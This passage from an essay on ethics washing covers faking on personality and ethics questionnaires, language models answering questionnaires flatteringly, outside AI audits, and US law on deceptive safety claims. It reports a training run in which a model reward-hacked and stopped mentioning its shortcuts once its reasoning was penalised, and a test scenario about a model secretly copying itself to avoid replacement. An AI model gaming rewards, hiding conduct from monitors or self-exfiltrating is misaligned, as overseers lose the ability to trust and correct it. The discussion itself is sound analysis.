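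| **Hu and Connelly** | The same people, as applicants and with little at stake | Conscientiousness 0.59, extraversion 0.44 |

Salgado explains the gap between applicants and instructed fakers as the difference between typical and maximum performance. An experiment that tells everyone to make the best possible impression measures how far people can raise their scores, while a real selection process measures how far applicants usually raise them. Some applicants answer honestly, and they may fear that an interviewer will catch them faking or may not want a job that doesn't suit them.

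Applicants also seem to exaggerate selectively. Birkeland and colleagues found that the traits with the biggest differences changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that people inflate whatever they think the employer wants. Nearly every question on an ethics questionnaire is about the quality the assessor is looking for, unlike on a personality test, where many questions are about other traits. The effect for conscientiousness is therefore probably a better guide to ethics questionnaires than the effect for extraversion.

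If researchers inflated their SPERET answers as much as applicants inflated conscientiousness in Hu and Connelly's studies, the average score would rise moderately, by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. People could raise their scores much more if they tried.

### Whether faked scores are still useful

The review *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025) concludes that faking makes personality tests less predictive, but that they remain useful. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that the tests predicted job performance consistently better when little was at stake. Before either paper, Salgado had concluded in 2005 that faking had no effect on how well the tests predict job performance.

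This offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to select researchers with an ethics questionnaire. Conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.33 with job performance across the 133 studies in Salgado's summary, so they could lose some accuracy and still be useful. But none of the three ethics questionnaires is known to correlate with conduct.

Salgado found that only two ways to deal with faking had worked. One is to warn applicants that the assessor will check for distortion and penalise it. The other is to compare applicants with one another instead of with people who had nothing to gain. This comparison corrects for the average amount of inflation, but those who exaggerate more than other applicants still gain an advantage. A warning may discourage exaggeration, though on an ethics form it would be more convincing if the assessor had records of conduct to check.

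*Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) rejects the view of some psychologists that employers should welcome faking. One defender of this view points out that Disney staff have to look cheerful while children stamp on their feet, so an applicant who can't fake a cheerful answer may be wrong for the job. Tett and Simonet reply that predicting performance is not enough, and that a test should measure the trait it claims to measure.

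This argument may work for theme parks, but it works badly for ethics. A cheerful manner is part of what Disney's customers pay for, even if the employee is miserable. Research participants need someone to protect their data, and a researcher who is merely good at sounding concerned does not do that. Selecting for self-presentation would give an institution more people skilled at ethics washing.

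### Learning what the assessor wants

Faking also requires knowing which answers score well. König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu point out that mistaken assumptions about how a personality test is scored can make it harder for applicants to fake well, so information about the test might make faking easier. SPERET would probably show this effect, because its item about trusting others to deal with ethical issues is scored oddly. Someone who had read the scoring instructions would know to agree with that item, even if they were no more reflective than other respondents.

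Several writers on professional education doubt that teachers can grade reflection without encouraging students to put on an act, even though essays seem harder to fake than ratings. In *Faking it or hating it*, Hobbs (2007) studied compulsory reflection on a short course for people training to teach English. Trainees resented the assignments, and some wrote what they thought their tutors wanted to read. Hobbs concluded that assessment gets in the way of honest reflection, particularly for beginners who have had little time to learn how to reflect.

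Macfarlane and Gourlay (2009), in *The reflection game*, make a similar complaint about teaching courses for new university lecturers. They argue that these courses reward a story of penitence, in which the lecturer confesses to old faults and describes converting to the methods the course recommends. A lecturer who tried those methods and sensibly went back to the old ones has a story that the course rewards less, although it may have taken more thought.

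People normally have something to lose by admitting a mistake, which makes the admission believable. This is no longer true when a grader gives marks for the admission, so graders can't treat self-criticism as a sign of honesty. A researcher who wrote "I used to neglect my participants' privacy, but this course has changed me" might be sincere or might be imitating last year's best essay.

De la Croix and Veen (2018) take the problem further in *The reflective zombie*, an article about medical education. Philosophers sometimes imagine a zombie that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. De la Croix and Veen imagine a medical student who, without really reflecting, writes everything a model of reflection calls for, such as a description of an event, the feelings it caused and a lesson for next time. A teacher who marks with a checklist would give this student full marks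 but might fail one who reflects in an unusual way. They recommend that teachers allow for many forms of reflection and rely less on checklists.

The zombie argument shows that a checklist can reward an empty essay, but not how often this happens. Macfarlane and Gourlay wrote a short critical essay, not a study, and Hobbs examined one course. None of the three compared graded with ungraded reflection. Some of Hobbs's trainees might have written equally insincere essays if they had not been graded, and others might have written nothing.

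### The case for assessment

Teachers who grade reflection can reply that students reasonably take a grade as a sign of what matters. A medical student with an anatomy exam on Friday is unlikely to spend Thursday evening on a voluntary essay about a difficult patient. Even a student who writes insincerely has to remember the patient, and that might lead to a thought the student hadn't planned.

Far more authors wrote about ethics when NeurIPS required it than when ISMIR made it optional. This is some evidence for requiring people to write about ethics, but not for scoring what they write. A teacher could require a reflective essay and give credit for handing it in, without grading its sincerity or insight.

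However, students who get credit for submitting any essay may put in as little effort as many NeurIPS authors did. Some form of assessment may be needed to get more than a sentence copied from the instructions.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review suggests that assessors could look at what researchers would change in their projects. Funding depended on the review, but the panel asked about these changes and did not score how reflective the researchers were as people. Researchers could still promise a change for show, but somebody could later check whether they had made it.

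The claim that evaluation turns reflection into performance is therefore too strong as a general rule. Judging by the faking studies, people would likely inflate a self-report score that affected their careers, though probably by a moderate amount. There is much less evidence on graded essays. Campbell's more worrying prediction, that people would also reflect less, has not been tested for ethics questionnaires. The incentive to exaggerate also depends on the assessor. Reviewers of NLP papers did not seem to favour authors who ticked "yes" to everything, so those authors had little reason to exaggerate to impress them.

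### Language models that answer questionnaires

Researchers now also give language models questionnaires, partly to find out how safe or biased the models are. Companies train most of these models to be helpful and inoffensive, and their answers tend to describe them favorably.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much instructions changed the answers of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played the same 50 invented personalities and rated how accurately 60 statements described each one, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The second instruction shifted answers in the flattering direction for all five personality traits in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

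The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair concerned different traits but were almost equally flattering. A model had to indicate which was more accurate, and by how much, so it could no longer rate itself favorably on every trait. With this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, although some models still changed their answers noticeably.

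The pairs usually recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did. Okada and colleagues could check this because they had written the characters themselves. The comparison may be unfair to the pairs, which produced only 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues suggest using ratings when there is little pressure to look good, and matched pairs when a questionnaire serves as a safety or fairness test.

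Matched pairs generally reduce faking in people too, and an ethics questionnaire could use them. A researcher might have to choose between "I often think about who could misuse my work" and "I make time to help colleagues who have fallen behind". Pairing two statements about ethical reflection would not work as well, because someone who never thinks about either concern would still have to choose one, and the answer would show only which ranked higher, not whether it was strong. Even when each pair covers different virtues, a statistical model is needed to turn the choices into scores that can be compared between people.

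Reducing flattery does not make the answers a guide to behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's replies to short hypothetical questions reveal little about what it will do as an agent, when software connects it to tools that let it act. In one example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it would. An agent at work would instead receive a stream of emails, lunch plans, file listings and a fire safety policy, with the replacement mentioned in passing in one of the emails. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or ask it to choose between two options.

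The agent also acts over many steps, and each action changes what it sees next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think these differences make it unsafe to assume that the answers carry over to the agent's actions. They call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Their objection also applies to the matched pairs, because Okada and colleagues checked the models' answers against invented characters, not against the models' own actions.

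### Google's training result

The clearest demonstration of Goodhart's law in this area comes from training AI models. A model can sometimes earn a reward through a shortcut, such as making a faulty program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check it for signs of such shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's products, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning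 might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned would have increased from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions, though it comes from one small run.

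Models are comparable to people to the extent that assessors of both reward or punish descriptions of conduct, which are easier to change than the conduct itself. A student who loses marks for admitting a lapse has a reason to leave out the next one, just as the lecturers Macfarlane and Gourlay describe have a reason to confess. This can happen without a plan to deceive, because training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher reward, and students can pick up a successful style without deciding to be dishonest.

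In other respects the comparison is weak. Training changes a model over many repetitions, whereas filling in one form barely changes a job applicant. An applicant also has a career and a reputation to protect, and may feel guilty about lying. Okada and colleagues treat a model's scores as patterns in its answers, not as evidence of a human-like character, so Paulhus's distinction between deceiving others and deceiving oneself has no obvious equivalent. Their models also changed their answers when explicitly told to impress, so the experiment is closer to the studies of instructed faking than to those of real applicants.

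Models are also much easier to study than students. Google could compare two training runs and examine the solutions alongside the reasoning, which is how it found the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention. A teacher who grades an essay about a difficult patient usually hasn't seen how the student treated the patient.

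## Audits, inside access and legal inquiry

Outsiders seldom see how an AI company makes decisions, so they judge it mostly by what it publishes and what former employees say. In 2026 two other sources of evidence became more important. Some companies let outside evaluators work on their premises, and American regulators used their legal powers to demand documents.

### What an outside evaluator can find

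METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety documents before it had access close to an employee's. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

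METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. A company can therefore be right about its conduct and still publish poor evidence for it, so a weak report is not proof of a hidden danger.

METR saw some private material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, but published its original review alongside the updated one and recommended reading the original. Otherwise readers might have seen only the corrected report and a favourable verdict on it.

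On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls within those categories.

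### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much it matters who controls redactions. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

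In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a difference METR found between Anthropic's public and private wording. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's best estimate was also just below two, and it considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

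The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out its doubts. The omission mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Counting words in the public report would not have revealed this. METR was able to publish the criticism, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour.

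Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But a company could give the same explanation to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers couldn't tell the difference. One remedy would be to let a third party who has seen the evidence rule on disputed redactions.

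### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

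| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, on four agreed questions | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| **Conclusions** | METR's own; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research's own | Transluce's own |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
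| **Other limits on publication** | None reported | Can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on what employees say is serious because a worried employee may describe something that appears in no document. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI refused, but readers may never learn what the employee said. The ban on results about internal models also matters because a company may use its most capable models for months before releasing them. In both cases OpenAI's board would know more than the public, because its safety committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

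In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors had a very narrow scope and could not read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

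Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. But it is too early to call the promise broken, because OpenAI presents this as a first phase and Transluce plans to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If access is still this narrow after that, the case that this is ethics washing will be much stronger.

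### How an audit becomes a display

A company can advertise that it works with independent auditors, just as it can advertise an ethics board. If a company with 40 products invites an auditor to examine one, the auditor may do excellent work and find nothing wrong, but "independently audited" on the company's home page would mislead anyone who thought it covered the other 39. This can happen without anyone lying, as with the inspections that Meyer and Rowan thought turned into ceremonies.

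Companies also choose their auditors. They may deny strict evaluators access after a critical report and invite lenient ones back, so those who remain could be too lenient on average even if each is honest. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new ones while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted to remove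 secret details, not to approve whole reports. The allegation comes from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply partly confirms it. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's earlier call for publication "without editorial control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

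Gyges is right about authority, and METR's published criticism can't replace it. But METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate is a reason to doubt that its reviews are only for show. Social ties might still influence which questions its staff think to ask, and readers of its reports couldn't tell.

An assessor can also do useful work that isn't really an audit. According to OpenAI, the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. If so, it may make the models safer, but OpenAI should not count it as public scrutiny.

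Auditors first need a claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might escape human control. Auditors have no agreed rules for judging whether an AI company is "responsible", as they do for checking financial accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would at least show readers how thoroughly an "audited" company or system had been checked.

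An audit is more believable when the auditor has published something unflattering and the company has changed something as a result. It also helps to know what the auditor was not allowed to see. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A long list of refusals would be informative even if the report found no problems. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay can protect users, provided the report still describes the problems.

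### Deceptive claims under American law

A company can't dismiss a regulator as it can an evaluator it has invited in. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. This standard is close to the behavioural definition of ethics washing, but it also requires that the claim matter to consumers.

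Specific claims are easier to test than vague ones. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision settled, so no court decided whether it had deceived anyone. The case would have been much weaker if the company had only said it cared about fairness, since courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery". The law therefore gives companies a reason both to check their specific claims and to make vaguer ones.

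The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models.

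A subpoena shows only that the FTC wants evidence. But the documents it obtains could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a company knew of a problem when it told customers its safeguards were working. If the FTC closes the inquiry without bringing a case, most of those documents will probably stay private.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states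 on industry-wide policies.

These are allegations, and a court may reject them. Even if ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice, the states would still need to show that OpenAI's statements had led reasonable users to expect something safer in order to prove deception. The wording of those statements will matter a great deal, because a company can truthfully say "we test for risks to children" about a product that hurts children, but it can't truthfully call that product "safe for children".

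OpenAI's reply does not contradict the allegations either. Its protections could be the best in the industry and still fall short of what it told parents. A charge of deception depends on whether the product matches OpenAI's own claims, so evidence about other chatbots would not settle it.

### State laws on safety claims

Some newer state laws require companies to make claims that others can test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of the most advanced models publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or whether they are following their framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

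SB 53 comes close to banning one kind of ethics washing. Before it, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and can make it vaguer and so harder to violate, for example by replacing a named committee with an unspecified "governance function". The law also focuses on catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. A false claim that a hiring program is fair would usually fall under consumer protection or discrimination law instead.

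SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. David Robinson's work on OpenAI's safety reports would probably have met this description, but Jacob Coxon's work on pretraining at Anthropic might not have. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, but it may not cover those who report a danger that is legal.

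New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may deter them more.

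Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These companies will then be unable to avoid scrutiny by not inviting auditors. However, a compulsory audit can also be performative if auditors check only that the required documents exist, and a vaguely worded requirement would encourage the symbolic compliance that Edelman described.

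### Combining several signs

Most investigators have neither subpoena power nor inside access, so they have to combine weaker signs, such as a company's refusal to answer questions about its ethics office. An invented example shows how much an investigator could learn from two such signs together. Suppose that 1,000 companies advertise an ethics office and that 300 of the offices are symbolic. An investigator's questions are ignored by 80% of the companies with symbolic offices and 40% of those with genuine ones. The investigator then learns, perhaps from former employees, which offices have never refused a project. This is true of 90% of the symbolic offices and 30% of the genuine ones.

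| | Symbolic offices | Genuine offices | Share that are symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All advertised offices** | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| **The company ignores questions** | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| **It ignores questions and the office has never refused a project** | 216 | 84 | 72% |

An office at a silent company is still slightly more likely to be genuine than symbolic. If the office has also never refused a project, the probability that it is symbolic rises to 72%, but only if the two signs are independent among genuine offices and among symbolic ones. They may not be, since a small company that makes spelling checkers might have nobody to answer letters and no projects worth refusing. If 60% of the genuine offices at silent companies had never refused a project, 168 of them would remain in the bottom row instead of 84, and the probability would fall to 56%.

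The assumed share of symbolic offices matters just as much. If only 10% of advertised offices were symbolic, the same two signs would give a probability of 40%, even if the signs were independent. Nobody has measured any of these rates for real companies, so an investigator can use the calculation to see which facts would matter most, but shouldn't publish the result as a finding.

Investigators can also unknowingly count the same evidence more than once. For example, five newspaper articles about a company's neglect of ethics may all rely on the same former employee.

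### False accusations

At 72%, an investigator who accused all 300 companies in the bottom row would be wrong about 84 of them. Some of those 84 might decide that publicizing their ethics work only brings trouble and stop doing it, like the "uninformed greens" in Lyon and Maxwell's model. Their ethics staff could lose influence if managers came to see them as a liability. Frequent false accusations would also help companies that are ethics washing, because the public would learn to ignore the charge.

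The amount of evidence an investigator needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A probability of 46% is a good reason to ask again or to look for former employees, since a wrong guess does little harm. It may also justify an urgent private inquiry if the company sells software that could get someone deported. A public accusation needs dated evidence of a specific mismatch between what the company claimed and what it did. The company should have a chance to reply before publication, as it may have refused a project that the investigator doesn't know about.

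The wording of the accusation should match the evidence. Readers can assess, and the company can rebut, a statement such as "The company did not answer our questions, and two former employees could not recall a refused project." Those are two weak signs about one office, and they do not support the broader claim that the company is ethics washing.

### When companies learn the signs

Once investigators publish the signs they look for, companies can adapt. In the invented example, a symbolic office could hire somebody to write polite replies. If the rate of silence among symbolic offices fell to 40%, the same as among genuine ones, silence would no longer help investigators distinguish the two. A symbolic office could also make the second sign unreliable by refusing one already doomed project a year.

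Records that existed before anyone asked for them are harder to fake. An investigator could ask for the sales forecast for a refused project, dated before the refusal, to see what the company gave up. Auditors should also pick the cases themselves. A company that knows an auditor will examine three launches out of 50, but not which three, has to prepare all 50 properly or risk having a poorly prepared one examined. Evaluators with access to a company's files could use both methods, but not if the company chooses which files they see.

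Some adaptation is welcome. A company might give its ethics office a veto only because investigators have started asking about vetoes. If the office then blocks a harmful product, the people it would have harmed are better off, whatever the managers' motives were.
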